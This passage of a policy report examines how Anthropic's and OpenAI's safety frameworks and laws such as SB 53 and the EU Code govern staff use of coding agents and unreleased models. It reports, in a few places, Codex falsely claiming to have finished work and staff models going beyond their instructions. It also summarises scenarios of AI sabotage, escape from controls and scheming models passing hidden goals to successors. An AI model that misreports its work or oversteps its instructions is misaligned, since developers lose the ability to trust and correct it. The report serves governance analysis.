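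There is even less evidence about Codex. When OpenAI made Codex generally available in October 2025, almost five months after the launch, it said that almost all its engineers used the agent, up from just over half in July. It was also already citing 70 percent more merged pull requests. Given the July figure, the share of engineers using Codex before the launch was probably smaller. But the figures don't show how many people were using the agent in April 2025 or how much of OpenAI's code it wrote. The best available evidence for those weeks is the recollections of the people who built it.

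## What safety frameworks and laws required of internal use

Little evidence survives from the months before the two launches, partly because nobody had to produce any. When Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI released Codex in May, no law in force dealt with how a developer used its own advanced models internally. Each company had only its safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous model capabilities to safeguards. Each wrote and interpreted its own framework and could change it.

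### Anthropic's policy when Claude Code launched

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024, about a month after Cherny wrote his prototype, and was still in force on 24 February 2025. It defined its Deployment Standards as measures for safe use by customers and by "internal users (i.e., our employees)", but the standards applied to models. Every Anthropic model then had to meet the ASL-2 standard, which required the company to publish model cards, enforce a usage policy, train the model to refuse harmful requests and give users a way to report vulnerabilities. These requirements did not include a check on programs that let a model run commands on an engineer's computer.

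The threshold most relevant to a coding agent was the one for AI research and development. A model would reach it if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", or if it dramatically sped up AI progress. Anthropic defined the second condition as two years of growth in effective training compute, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, within one year. Effective training compute counts better methods as well as more hardware, and Anthropic estimated that it had grown about 35-fold a year over that period. Two years of growth would be 35 times 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold. A tool that wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code was far below this threshold.

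Anthropic also set an earlier, simpler checkpoint, the ability to do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" without help. Once a model reached it, Anthropic would have to test for the full threshold, and it aimed to have stronger security in place by then. The launch post for Claude Code highlighted tasks that took 45 minutes or more by hand, which suggests that the checkpoint was still some way off.

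Anthropic had to run its full tests on a model when the model's effective compute had grown fourfold, or when six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model had built up. It counted "agent scaffolding", another term for a harness, among those improvements. Claude Code could therefore have been one reason to retest an existing model after six months, but this rule did not require Anthropic to test Claude Code before giving it to staff.

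The closest thing to a requirement on the early tool was in Anthropic's ASL-2 security standard. It required the company to isolate its systems from one another so that any one failure did limited damage, and to control where copies of the model weights were stored. An agent with terminal access could undermine both protections. But the standard does not mention agents, and Anthropic wrote that later versions would address the danger of an AI system working against its operators.

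If staff had Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release, Anthropic had to assess the model, and it did. It is less clear whether staff had to wait for the result, because the policy's glossary does not define deployment and Anthropic allowed itself about a month to finish testing after a model became notably more capable. A staff coding tool on a model below the thresholds therefore required no check, notice or published account. For a model it never released, Anthropic said only that it would "likely" share test results with the American government.

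### OpenAI's framework when Codex launched

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025, a month before the cloud version of Codex came out. An older version from December 2023 applied while staff were trying the first prototypes. The new version covered agents used only inside the company more explicitly than Anthropic's policy did. It applied to "any agentic system (including significant agents deployed only internally)" that substantially advanced the capability frontier. In principle, OpenAI could therefore have to test an in-house tool it had no plans to sell.

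Codex probably did not meet that condition, because codex-1 was close to the existing o3 and so hardly a substantial advance. OpenAI assessed it anyway and placed it below High in every category. It is harder to say whether the framework covered the months in which staff ran prototypes on o3 itself. OpenAI planned to release o3, so it had to test the model "prior to deployment", but like Anthropic it did not spell out whether giving a few colleagues a prototype counted as deployment. The Safety Advisory Group settles such doubts about scope. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on a deployment and can do so without the group.

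The thresholds also had different consequences for staff use:

| Category | What OpenAI had to do at High | What OpenAI had to do at Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Tighten security; add safeguards against misuse before external release | Halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal deployment | The same |
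| AI self-improvement | Tighten security | The same |

A coding agent would most naturally fall under the self-improvement category. Even for a model rated High in that category, OpenAI's main duty was to protect the model from theft, although in a separate passage on long-range autonomy it also promised a report on misalignment safeguards for any model at High. None of this applied to codex-1, which was below High. OpenAI had to test codex-1 and publish the results only because it was releasing the model, and it promised public disclosure only for "major deployments".

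### How the companies rewrote their rules

Anthropic revised its policy twice in the spring of 2025. Version 2.1, of 31 March, split the research threshold in two. Version 2.2, of 14 May, narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the main danger at the lower research threshold was sabotage by AI systems inside the company. It had written this by the week Codex launched, but its models had not reached the threshold at which it would have to act.

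Anthropic replaced much of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, the same day its staff got Claude Mythos Preview. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In the new version, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It reasoned that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace.

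For internal use, Anthropic replaced a firm promise to stop with a duty to report. It recommends that the industry adopt measures such as walling off sensitive systems, reviewing code and monitoring what models do inside the company. Anthropic itself commits to describing such measures in a Risk Report every three to six months.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, is the latest version and the clearest on internal use. It requires a Risk Report to cover an internal model if the company judges that the model poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models in earlier reports. This includes, at a minimum, any model that Anthropic uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If Anthropic reaches that judgement between reports, it must publish an analysis of the model within 30 days.

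The 30 days start when the company judges a model to be significantly riskier, not when staff get access to it. Anthropic published its account of Mythos Preview 42 days after staff access began. Under the July wording, it would have been on time if Anthropic had made that judgement on the twelfth day or later, but outsiders could not have known when it did. Anthropic had also adjusted this rule in May, so the July wording is only a guide to what applied in the spring.

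Version 3.4 of the policy does not require Anthropic to test a model before staff get it, so the 24 hours of tests before Mythos Preview were voluntary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on a review process before internal deployment and on sandboxes and blocking classifiers for staff use. Under the policy, Anthropic must either keep to the safeguards in a Risk Report or report that it has changed them, so it could drop the review if it reported the change.

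OpenAI's framework was unclear about when internal use required safeguards, which made it a poor guide for deciding on staff access. For a model treated as High in cybersecurity, as GPT-5.3-Codex was, its table requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment without further conditions. But the neighbouring column, on risks, describes a model that escapes OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The text allows OpenAI's later reading, that the safeguards also depended on autonomy, but does not favour it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the revision, had qualified its list of safeguards for internal deployment with the word "probably".

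The framework had its greatest effect on unreleased work in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an upcoming model with strong cyber abilities. It paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*.

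OpenAI wrote that day that the risks of developing and testing models in-house grow as the models become more capable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The company also described a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release, with alignment tests and close monitoring. These changes all came after the five cases.

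### SB 53, the EU Code and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 deals more directly with internal use than any other law already in force. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

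This law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of such risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the company tells the office it will follow another reasonable schedule. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests, so the public does not see them.

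SB 53 covers models, not tools, so a company that builds a new harness around an existing model owes no separate notice. In theory, its framework should still account for what the harness lets the model do. The law also does not require a company to test a new model before staff get it. The public safety report it requires is due when a developer makes a model available to third parties, which do not include employees.

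The law may affect internal use mainly by requiring companies to follow their published commitments. If OpenAI relied on the Preparedness Framework to comply, the meaning of the framework's unclear line about internal deployment became a legal question in January 2026, a month before GPT-5.3-Codex came out.

Companies can limit this exposure by writing a separate document to comply with the law. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it handles SB 53's definitions in separate compliance frameworks. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance framework contains "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". If Calvin is right, the company's promises about staff use are mostly in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has less legal force. Amodei answered his criticisms at length and pointed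 to Anthropic's costly choices, such as delaying Mythos and its position on SB 53.

Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The legal duties it covers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, not tools. It requires a safety framework and a report to the EU's AI Office on each model by the time the model goes on the European market.

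It is uncertain how far the Code applies to staff use. Signatories must assess a model's risks over its whole life, including its development before release. But a recital of the AI Act exempts a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. An agent that writes the code of ChatGPT or Claude might well be essential to such a product, while one that only helps researchers with experiments might not be, even though it could be more dangerous.

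OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public summary for the Code. The company also keeps its Preparedness Framework, partly for practices that go beyond the law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after all the events described here. Its final version closely follows SB 53 and includes the duty to address catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its own models. It covers the same kind of large developer but sets a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents. It also focuses on models. GovAI traces all three laws to the companies' own frameworks, which may be why the laws, like the frameworks, overlook harnesses.

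### The rules applied to the five cases

The RAISE Act is not in this table because it would not have applied to any of the cases. Where a law was not yet in force, the entry describes what it would have required.

| Case | Company framework | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 2024 to 2025 | Nothing for the tool; an assessment of 3.7 Sonnet as a new model | Not in force. No notice for the tool, and the models may have been too small to count | Not in force. A report on each new model, none on the tool |
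| Codex, late 2024 to May 2025 | Tests and a published result for the release; unclear for the prototypes on o3 | Not in force. A summary to the state if OpenAI had assessed internal use and o3 was large enough | Not in force. A report on the model at release |
| Claude Code writing its own code, and Cowork | Nothing new, since the model was already public | In force from January 2026. No notice for Cowork | In force. A report on the model only |
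| GPT-5.3-Codex | Tests before release; misalignment safeguards for large-scale staff use, on the plainer reading | In force for the last five weeks. A summary of any internal-use assessment, and a public report at release | In force. A report at release |
| Unreleased models in 2026 | Anthropic: a published analysis if it judged the risk significantly higher. OpenAI: tests if the agent was a substantial advance | In force. A confidential summary of any internal-use assessment | In force. No clear duty before release |

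On its plainer reading, OpenAI's framework would have required safeguards before a large number of employees used a model, but OpenAI rejected that reading. The other rules let each company decide when staff could start. They required more in the later cases, but mostly reports after the fact.

The table lists almost no requirements for the two cases with a harness around a public model. That is reasonable for catastrophic risk, since outsiders could test the same model, but less so for ordinary damage such as deleted files or broken services, which was the realistic danger in 2024. Neither the frameworks nor these laws are meant to address harm that small, so the companies' normal security practices have to handle it.

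### The case for rules on internal use

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., April 2025) is still the fullest argument for regulating internal deployment. It describes two dangers. In the first, a company hands much of its AI research to a model that is secretly pursuing other goals, and the model passes those goals on to its successors before anyone notices. In the second, the model follows instructions, and the company or a small group within it gains enormous power without the public or the government knowing.

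Both dangers could grow without a product launch, so rules that start at release would come too late. Stix and colleagues pointed out that governments regulate other fields whether or not anything is sold. Laboratories, for example, need permission to work with dangerous pathogens.

They recommended that companies:

- extend their safety frameworks to internal use, with tests for scheming (a model covertly working against its developer) and controls on what models can do;
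- write policies on which employees and AI systems may use a model, and for what;
- set up a team to run internal deployment and a separate board to oversee it;
- give selected outsiders, governments above all, key facts about internal systems;
- prepare emergency plans together with governments.

Staff use in 2026 supports part of Stix and colleagues' argument. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's long-horizon model both went beyond their instructions while only employees and a few others had them, so the first signs of trouble did appear before release. But the companies described incidents that they could contain, and neither reported a model with hidden goals. The incidents support the case for monitoring and incident reporting, but they are little help in judging how likely the disasters that worried Stix and colleagues are. The scenario of a power-seeking company also remains speculative.

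Both companies have since adopted versions of several recommendations, including monitoring, alignment tests before staff access, and reports that cover internal models. Supporters of regulation can reply that the companies did most of this voluntarily and can therefore undo it. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause is the best example.

### The case against

The main practical objection to restricting internal use is that companies use staff testing to find faults before customers do. Early testing exposed Codex's false claims that it had finished work, and wide staff use exposed the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview. If a rule kept models from employees until the models were provably safe, the public would be the first to encounter some faults.

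This is a good argument against a long ban on staff use, but a weak one against a short check. Anthropic's check on Mythos Preview took only a day. A rule could also widen access in steps, as OpenAI did when it restored access to its long-horizon model for a small group first.

Opponents can also say that early coding tools ran on public models, which left little for a regulator to examine. This is true of Cowork and of Claude Code in its first months, but not of the first version of Codex, which ran on the unreleased o3, or of the staff models of 2026. Rules based on a model's capabilities already exempt harmless cases, so the objection is mostly a reason to set the threshold well.

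However, competitors can learn from a report on an internal model what a company has and roughly how good it is, months before they would otherwise know. Anthropic allows itself to redact trade secrets from its Risk Reports, along with material that is legally protected, private or dangerous to publish. Until July it showed the complete version to all regular staff, and it now promises to show it to at least 200 of them. SB 53 keeps the summaries confidential, which avoids giving competitors this information but leaves the public no better informed.

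Safeguards take time and computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of compute. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Both companies accepted these burdens voluntarily, so they can evidently bear them, but a smaller developer may not be able to. A company that believes its rivals will not adopt such safeguards also has a reason to drop its own.

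Perhaps the most serious difficulty is writing a rule that stays sensible. Anthropic abandoned fixed lists of controls for future models because it found them "overly rigid". It has revised its threshold for automated research twice since February 2026, in April and July, and admits that the threshold is hard to define precisely. A company can fix a bad definition in weeks, but a legislature may need years, which favours laws that require a developer to explain and follow its own rules, as SB 53 does, over laws that prescribe the tests. However, a law like SB 53 will be weak if the company publishes weak rules.

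Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has long supported mandatory risk assessments when models are released commercially. According to Mathur, he now proposes that companies also assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or deploy it internally, and that regulators be able to stop them from doing either. No rule in force during the five cases let anyone outside the companies block either step.

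Anthropic's own draft federal bill, which leaked this autumn, got a less favorable response. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to stop a dangerous model. thezvi thought the draft was stronger in some ways than the Senate bill it was based on and weaker in others, and was not convinced that it would be better than passing nothing.
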